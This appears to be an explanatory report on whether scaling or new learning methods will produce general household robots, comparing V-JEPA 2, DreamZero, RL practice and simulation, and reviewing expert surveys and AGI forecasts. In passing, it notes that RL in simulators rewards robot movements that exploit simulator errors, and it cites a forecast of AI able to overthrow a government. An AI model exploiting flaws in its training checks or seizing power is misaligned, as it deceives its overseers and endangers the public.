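Factory results would be better evidence about generality if companies published how their robots perform when something changes. Google DeepMind could report how *Gemini Robotics 2.5* does on a part it has never handled, or during its first hour at another plant, before anyone collects data there. AgiBot could report how many days of engineering a second production line takes compared with the first. If that number kept falling towards zero as its models grew, without a new learning method, it would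 be stronger evidence for scaling than a rise in the success rate from, say, 99.9% to 99.99%.

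## Tests of the proposed new methods

Hardly any published trials use equal data and compute to compare a new learning method with ordinary imitation in unfamiliar places. Robotics groups usually compare their new model with another group's existing model, and the two differ in size and pretraining as well as in method.

### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tested his JEPA design (short for joint-embedding predictive architecture) on robot arms before he left the company. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on video clips with patches missing. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which serve as a summary, and a predictor network estimates the numbers for the hidden patches. Training reduces the error

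|P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|,

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The encoder can leave unpredictable details out of its summary, but it could also give every clip the same summary, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The researchers guard against this by taking the target from Ē, which gradient descent doesn't adjust directly.

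The encoder had up to 1 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of teleoperated robot arms. This predictor is a world model because it estimates the next summary from the current summary and a proposed movement.

The robot chooses its movements by search. A person supplies a photograph of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts a summary of each result, and measures how far each is from the summary of the photograph. It samples again around the best candidates, repeating this for ten rounds. The robot then makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres, looks again and plans the next. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

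Meta tested the system in two labs that don't appear in Droid, with unfamiliar objects. These are the results from one lab, with ten attempts at each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Moving a cup to a new place | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Moving a box to a new place | 50% | 10% | 0% |

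V-JEPA 2 did better at moving the cup than at merely grasping it, probably because results from only ten attempts are noisy. But the models' success rates at moving objects differ by too much to be chance.

Octo, a VLA from 2024, was pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained on all of Droid. V-JEPA 2 used only about 23,000 robot recordings but made up for this with a million hours of video. Octo was also not the strongest model available, since Physical Intelligence had already tested π0.5 in unfamiliar homes. The trial is therefore good evidence that internet video can replace a lot of robot data, but weak evidence that predicting summaries works better than imitation.

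The comparison with Cosmos, a video generator that Nvidia pretrained on 20 million hours of video, bears more directly on LeCun's objection to predicting every detail. Both models ran on the same chip and planned by searching through candidate movements. V-JEPA 2 could check about 500 candidates a second and Cosmos about three. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement with a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and would have needed 40 minutes to check as many. The result so far supports LeCun on efficiency, but it doesn't show which model predicts better without a time limit.

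Moving an object also required three photographs of it: in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have no photographs of the finished job or the steps leading to it.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a later JEPA that learns its summaries, its predictions and the robot's movements together instead of in stages. The model's success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%. It also planned 32 times faster. However, when it learned by copying demonstrations, it was only "competitive" with established methods.

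LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are still brittle.

### Predicting video and movement together

Nvidia researchers took the route LeCun argues against and got better results than he might have expected. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Ye, Ge and colleagues turned a video generator with 14 billion parameters into a robot model called DreamZero. It predicts what the cameras will see and how the robot will move, using the identity

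p(video, movements | past) = p(video | past) × p(movements | video, past).

A video generator already estimates the first factor. The second is the chance that particular movements would produce the events in the video. DreamZero learns both in one network. To generate the next 1.6 seconds of video and movements, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in several steps. The robot carries out the movements, and the software then replaces the generated frames with real camera images, so mistakes in the generated video don't accumulate.

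DreamZero trained on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Nvidia tested it in other places with unfamiliar objects, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On familiar tasks it averaged 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5% against 16.3%.

Partial credit makes these results look better than they are. In a separate test of new tasks on a one-armed robot, DreamZero scored 49% for progress but finished only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two VLAs finished 5 and 3. With so few finished attempts, DreamZero's lead over the better VLA could easily be luck.

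The comparison was fairer than most because all the models trained on the same 500 hours, with the same number of steps and examples per step. The best VLAs had also pretrained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. But DreamZero had benefited from pretraining on web video, and it used more compute per training step because its network is larger and also predicts video.

The choice of data may also have favoured DreamZero. Nvidia collected varied recordings with little repetition because it expected VLAs to have trouble learning from them. VLAs without earlier robot training scored almost zero, even on simple pick-up tasks. DreamZero's score on easy tasks fell from 50% to 33% when Nvidia trained it on 500 hours of repetitive recordings instead, but Nvidia reported no VLA result for that data. After every model trained on another 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single task,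 the best VLAs did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, and worse only at packing fruit. Video prediction may help mainly when demonstrations of the task are scarce, as they usually are in an unfamiliar home.

Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing the new tasks raised DreamZero's progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so this gain is encouraging but uncertain.

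Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it generated rather than the movements. When the video showed the wrong action, the robot carried it out. Better video generators should therefore make better robots, but the approach takes a lot of computing power. The original version took 5.7 seconds to produce each set of movements. Nvidia cut this to 0.15 seconds, but only with two data-centre chips, whereas VLAs can run faster on consumer hardware. DreamZero also struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

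Other results for world action models are mixed. ΔWAM was only two points ahead of π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. At the start of December 2026, a world action model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the main RoboDojo table, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Its success rate was 36%. Nvidia has published DreamZero's weights, and the video company Runway describes a similar open-weight model in *Praxis-1*, so an outside laboratory could now run a comparison with equal compute.

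### Practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence's espresso robot, π\*0.6, improved through practice and human corrections, with a second network to judge its movements. The robot loses one point for every step it takes and a large number of points if it fails. The *advantage* of a movement is

A = (points scored over the next N steps) + V(later) − V(now),

where V is the second network's prediction of the points still to come (minus the number of steps remaining, if the attempt succeeds). Suppose the network expects 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects only 30. Then A = −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. Training treats a movement as good if A exceeds a threshold for the task.

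This kind of practice can fix a specific fault quickly. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Physical Intelligence did not compare practice with an equal amount of extra teleoperation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from more data about the task. The closest comparison used advantage-weighted regression, which in effect imitates the robot's better attempts and largely ignores the rest. Given the same data as π\*0.6, this method reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly, so RL's clearest advantage over selective imitation was speed.

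The trials also mostly measured reliability at practised jobs. The robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, but the company gave no success rate for that home. On LIBERO-Plus, practice in the original scenes had barely helped a VLA when the scenes changed.

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a faster method for delicate work. The VLA produces a compact summary of what it has perceived, called an RL token, and a small network learns from that summary how to adjust the movements. Because only the small network changes, the robot can learn in hours or even minutes. The method sped up the most precise stages of four tasks by up to three times, and the robot was sometimes faster than a human teleoperator. This is a promising answer to imitation's need for enormous amounts of data in precise work, although the robot still has to practise each task.

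The robot maker Humanoid runs RL around the clock on production tasks. *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that the company's robots improve predictably with more compute, as language models do. If other companies find the same, RL will be another method that developers can scale.

### Practice in rebuilt scenes

Practice on real robots is slow, partly because people have to judge each attempt and reset the scene. Vedder, who is also an author of *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's later general model, wants to move the practice into simulation. His plan for conventional simulators is to rebuild real scenes in them, train the model there with RL, and then return it to the real robot. He says most of the training compute for language models now goes into RL.

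Simulation could save a lot of time. Physical Intelligence allowed 200 seconds for each T-shirt, so 300 attempts could take a single robot 17 hours. A simulator with 10,000 copies of the scene could finish 10,000 attempts in 200 seconds, even if each copy ran only at real-world speed.

The danger is that the robot learns to succeed only in the simulator. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the gap as the difference between

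x′ = f_sim(x, u, e) and x′ = f_real(x, u),

where x is the current state, u is the robot's command, x′ is the next state and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of an object. RL can make the gap worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including movements that exploit its errors. *Fifty Failures a Day* argues that robots trained in simulation still fail too often when they have to touch real things, despite more than $30 billion of investment in robotics over 18 months.

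Vedder offers a research agenda rather than a trial, so there is no success rate to compare with that of imitation. Simulation has worked well for walking, but a floor is much easier to model than a wet sponge. A robot that had to scan a stranger's kitchen and practise overnight in simulation would not meet the standard of working there without data collected beforehand. The method would meet that standard only if practice in thousands of other simulated kitchens were enough.

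### Learning after deployment

Sutton and Silver want robots to keep learning throughout their working lives. Sutton says he can't yet build his full design. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet, according to Transformer.

The best evidence for Silver's approach is still AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without studying any human games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess and could start a new game at any time, whereas a household robot has no exact rules for its surroundings and can't reset them after breaking a glass.

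Robots have so far learned after deployment only in limited ways. π\*0.6 gathers a batch of attempts, stops, and retrains. Physical Intelligence starts each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, to help prevent the model from drifting. This is close to the opposite of what Sutton proposes, and suggests the problem he wants to solve is real. The RL token lets a robot learn while it practises, but only by changing a small network attached to a fixed one. Other systems adapt through memory. Physical Intelligence added long-term and short-term memory to its models in March 2026 so they could handle tasks of more than ten minutes, and GEN-1.5 can copy a short demonstration without changing its weights.

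None of these systems has a main network that keeps learning for months without forgetting. A company could test whether this matters by putting identical robots in the same homes for half a year. Some would learn continuously from their own experience, while others would receive a monthly update trained on data from the whole fleet. If the monthly updates worked as well, continual learning would be convenient but not necessary.

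### Explicit plans and symbols

Engineers can also combine a learned model with explicit planning. In V-JEPA 2, people wrote the search procedure and the network learned to predict the results. Go programs have long worked in a similar way.

Results are worse when people, or AI models acting as programmers, specify more of the solution. For Toropov's trial, GPT-6 Astra wrote a conventional control program in which one network outlined the objects, the software built a three-dimensional model of the scene, and a planner worked out a path for the arm. In the harder scenes, the program did far worse than Astra did by choosing movements directly. Even with one object and one container, it succeeded in only 60% of 20 scenes. Toropov also tested an approach closer to what advocates of symbols have in mind, in which Astra used a written description of the scene to choose from a menu of ready-made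 movements. This approach succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes.

The test is small, and an experienced team could probably do better, since the program took only a couple of evenings to build. More evidence supports limited combinations. For example, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding a separate object finder greatly improved a robot trained on the same demonstrations.

Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic procedures in a tool that it sells for generating scientific hypotheses, not for controlling robots. In an early demonstration, the tool designed a strong, flexible and lightweight sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that they found passable, so it isn't clear that the symbolic procedures were necessary.

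### How the new methods scale

Most of these methods still rely on large networks, and several improve as the networks grow. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy on six image and video recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. About 1 point came from using 11 times as many videos, 1.5 from enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, and the rest from longer training and longer, sharper clips. The larger encoder better predicted what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The researchers didn't measure how much these gains helped the robot.

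DreamZero provides more direct evidence. On easy pick-up tasks, its 5-billion-parameter version scored 21% for progress and its 14-billion-parameter version scored 50%. VLAs of both sizes, trained on the same varied data, scored zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that a larger network alone does not solve the VLAs' difficulty with such data. That counts against the strict reading, but these training runs used an eighth as many examples as the main one. Xiaomi's VLA improved with size after 20,000 hours of pretraining, so the VLAs in the DreamZero test may have needed more data rather than a different objective.

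JEPA and continual learning would be conceptual advances on the middle reading if they proved necessary, and RL probably would be too. DreamZero is harder to classify. Its training objective is new for a VLA but comes almost unchanged from video generation, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) applies the same idea to JEPA's summaries, so the rival designs are already merging. All of these methods train large networks by gradient descent, so their success would support the broad reading. Only a system that depended on hand-written plans or symbols could be evidence against that reading, and in Toropov's test such a system did much worse than a large network that chose the movements itself.

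## What researchers expect

Few trials have compared scaling with other approaches on equal terms, so people often rely on expert opinion. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its community that people cite on this question. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

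### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of 24 researchers that included Rodney Brooks. The society wanted its whole community's opinion, and 475 people replied. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of AI researchers, and few may have worked with robots.

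Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. A little over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gives the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may be a share of a smaller group that chose the AGI questions. The margin of error would be about 4 points for 475 randomly chosen people and about 7 for 150. Both margins are small next to 76%, and a bigger concern is that people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

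The wording fits the strict reading best, since "scaling up" suggests more of what already exists. But "current approaches" is vague. By March 2025, these approaches included reasoning models trained by RL, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" with those in mind was doubting much more than a larger model trained on more text. Live Science reported the question as one about large language models, which is narrower than what AAAI asked. Someone could also answer "unlikely" and still expect large networks trained by gradient descent to succeed with a better objective.

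Another result from the survey does count against the broad reading. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of members said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most wanted a large share of older, symbolic AI. AAAI had asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% said at least half, which is about 160 people, or a third of all respondents. It's also unclear what "half symbolic" means. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to play the piano, a respondent could have counted that as a success for either neural networks or symbolic AI.

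The survey predates nearly all the results that would test its respondents' views. Francesca Rossi, who led the project, said in the interview *Beyond big models* that some models could solve Olympiad problems but still failed at arithmetic that any schoolchild could do. Models have since proved famous conjectures. Rossi isn't a neutral judge, because she works at IBM, which published the interview and is developing systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

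AAAI's panel was less pessimistic about robots than the headline figure suggests. In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel saw no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level ability and thought researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks. It also argued that an agent can't learn to act by passively watching video. Figure's 30-home trial has since weakened that argument because human video helped the robot, though it also needed recordings of the chores.

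### Later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a regular panel of experts for forecasts that can be checked later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and the least optimistic quarter at 30% or less, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

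AI did it within about a year. If the chance was the same in each of the 15 years, a 60% chance by 2040 means a 1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6% chance in the first year, and even an 81% chance by 2040 means only about 10%. This suggests that the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at problems with checkable answers, though one surprise doesn't prove that they judge badly, since events with a 6% chance do happen. There is no equally clear test of their judgment about robots.

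The institute's eighth survey, in June 2026, asked when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Because it covers causes as well as dates, its design suits the question of scaling better than AAAI's single item. However, the survey came before Astra controlled robots in September and before the autumn's mathematical results, so even this panel's answers are already out of date.

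Small changes to a survey question can shift researchers' forecasts more than a year of progress does. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take.

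Sarma and colleagues also sort experts into camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's architectures, with incremental improvements, to be enough, which is close to the middle reading. "Paradigm shift advocates" think more is needed but, according to Sarma and colleagues, still expect the path to AGI to run through deep learning. On the broad reading, the two camps may not disagree. Sarma and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic possibility, that present systems can't even invent the architectures that would replace them.

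### Changes of mind

The heads of two leading laboratories have left room for new ideas. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", as Fortune (2025) reported, but he has also spoken of a new architecture still to be found. Someone can expect a better architecture without thinking the present one can't succeed, just as the LSTM might eventually have matched the transformer that largely replaced it.

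The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton and Sutskever, publicly shortened his AI timelines on 13 November 2026. He had once suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

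Mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are best at. A laboratory can usually find out whether a new training recipe works by trying it, without any theory of why. He argues that even the transformer drew on ideas that several researchers already had. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

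Patel also cites the companies' own figures. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies now give to AI, and better results would be stronger evidence.

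The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without these abilities. That is a good reply if robots need a method that somebody can find by running many quick trials. It is less convincing if they need a way to keep learning for months in people's homes, because each trial would take months. Epoch AI's October test of whether models can invent training methods also counts against Patel's view.

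In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work, but he now expects AI to do much of the missing research.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why AGI would take another three decades, so his estimate also seems to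 have moved earlier, unless he means different things by "AGI" and "full automation".

### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts of AGI provide little evidence about when robots will work in unfamiliar homes, because many definitions of AGI don't require the ability to handle physical objects. According to 董, a panel in Shanghai in July 2026 predicted that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to five years. If that means a robot like the one Yao Maoqing described, it would succeed at common tasks only 70–80% of the time.

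That may be a fairly modest target. If failures fell at the rate Xiaomi measured, Figure's robot would need about seven times as much data to go from 56% to 75% success in unfamiliar homes, and Figure expects its data to grow by much more than that. Going from three chores to whatever a householder asks for is harder. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would also fall well short of a competent adult.

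In the same month, Sutton gave a more cautious range of 5 to 20 years for general intelligence. He and the Shanghai panel could both be right, because his forecast isn't about household robots and the two ranges overlap at five years.

Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is surprisingly soon for someone who expects full automation in 2040, but the forecast is about speed at a simple task and doesn't require the robot to work in a home it has never seen.

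### Money behind the alternatives

LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than $1 billion, and investors have also backed World Labs. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to a figure cited by Sarma and colleagues. The money raised by AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence together is less than 1% of that.

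The comparison exaggerates investors' confidence in scaling, because much of the infrastructure serves existing customers and a young research company couldn't sensibly spend $300 billion. Investors can also fund alternatives without thinking they will probably work, since an investment that would return 50 times the money if it succeeded is worth making at any chance of success above 2%. All three companies also train large networks, so their investors are betting against the strict reading and perhaps the middle one, but not the broad one.

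### How much weight to give these opinions

Almost everyone quoted here gains if others believe them. Fortune notes that company leaders' predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware spending. Sarma and colleagues add that the spending then looks like evidence for the predictions, although the same firms are responsible for both. Critics have interests too. LeCun and Sutton run companies that pursue their own ideas. University researchers, who made up two thirds of AAAI's respondents, mostly can't afford to train the largest models, so much of their work would matter less if scale were all that mattered.

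Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Erdil's long estimate is a good example, because he runs a company dedicated to automating all work. Hassabis and Altman also allow that ideas may be missing, but they are a weaker example because their companies employ many of the people most likely to find those ideas.

Recent changes of mind are also less independent than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people reconsidered their forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. He covers new predictions by Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, among others. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within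 a year.

Forecasts on this question have a poor record, whether optimistic or sceptical. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction is made, although the evidence for this comes from a limited set of predictions. Any such forecast made before 2000 has already failed. Marcus suggested in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, as he had anticipated in 2012, but language models had barely begun to grow. Brooks gave examples of household tasks that today's humanoids could not do, and the examples were out of date within three months.

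Experts have also been unsure which methods would matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and their checklist included neural networks alongside Bayesian nets and swarm intelligence. The field has narrowed a great deal since then, so experts now agree much more about which methods matter. But most of their recent mistakes were in underestimating progress on text and mathematics. It would be risky to assume that they are also underestimating progress in robotics, because a laboratory can't check a folded towel as easily as a proof.
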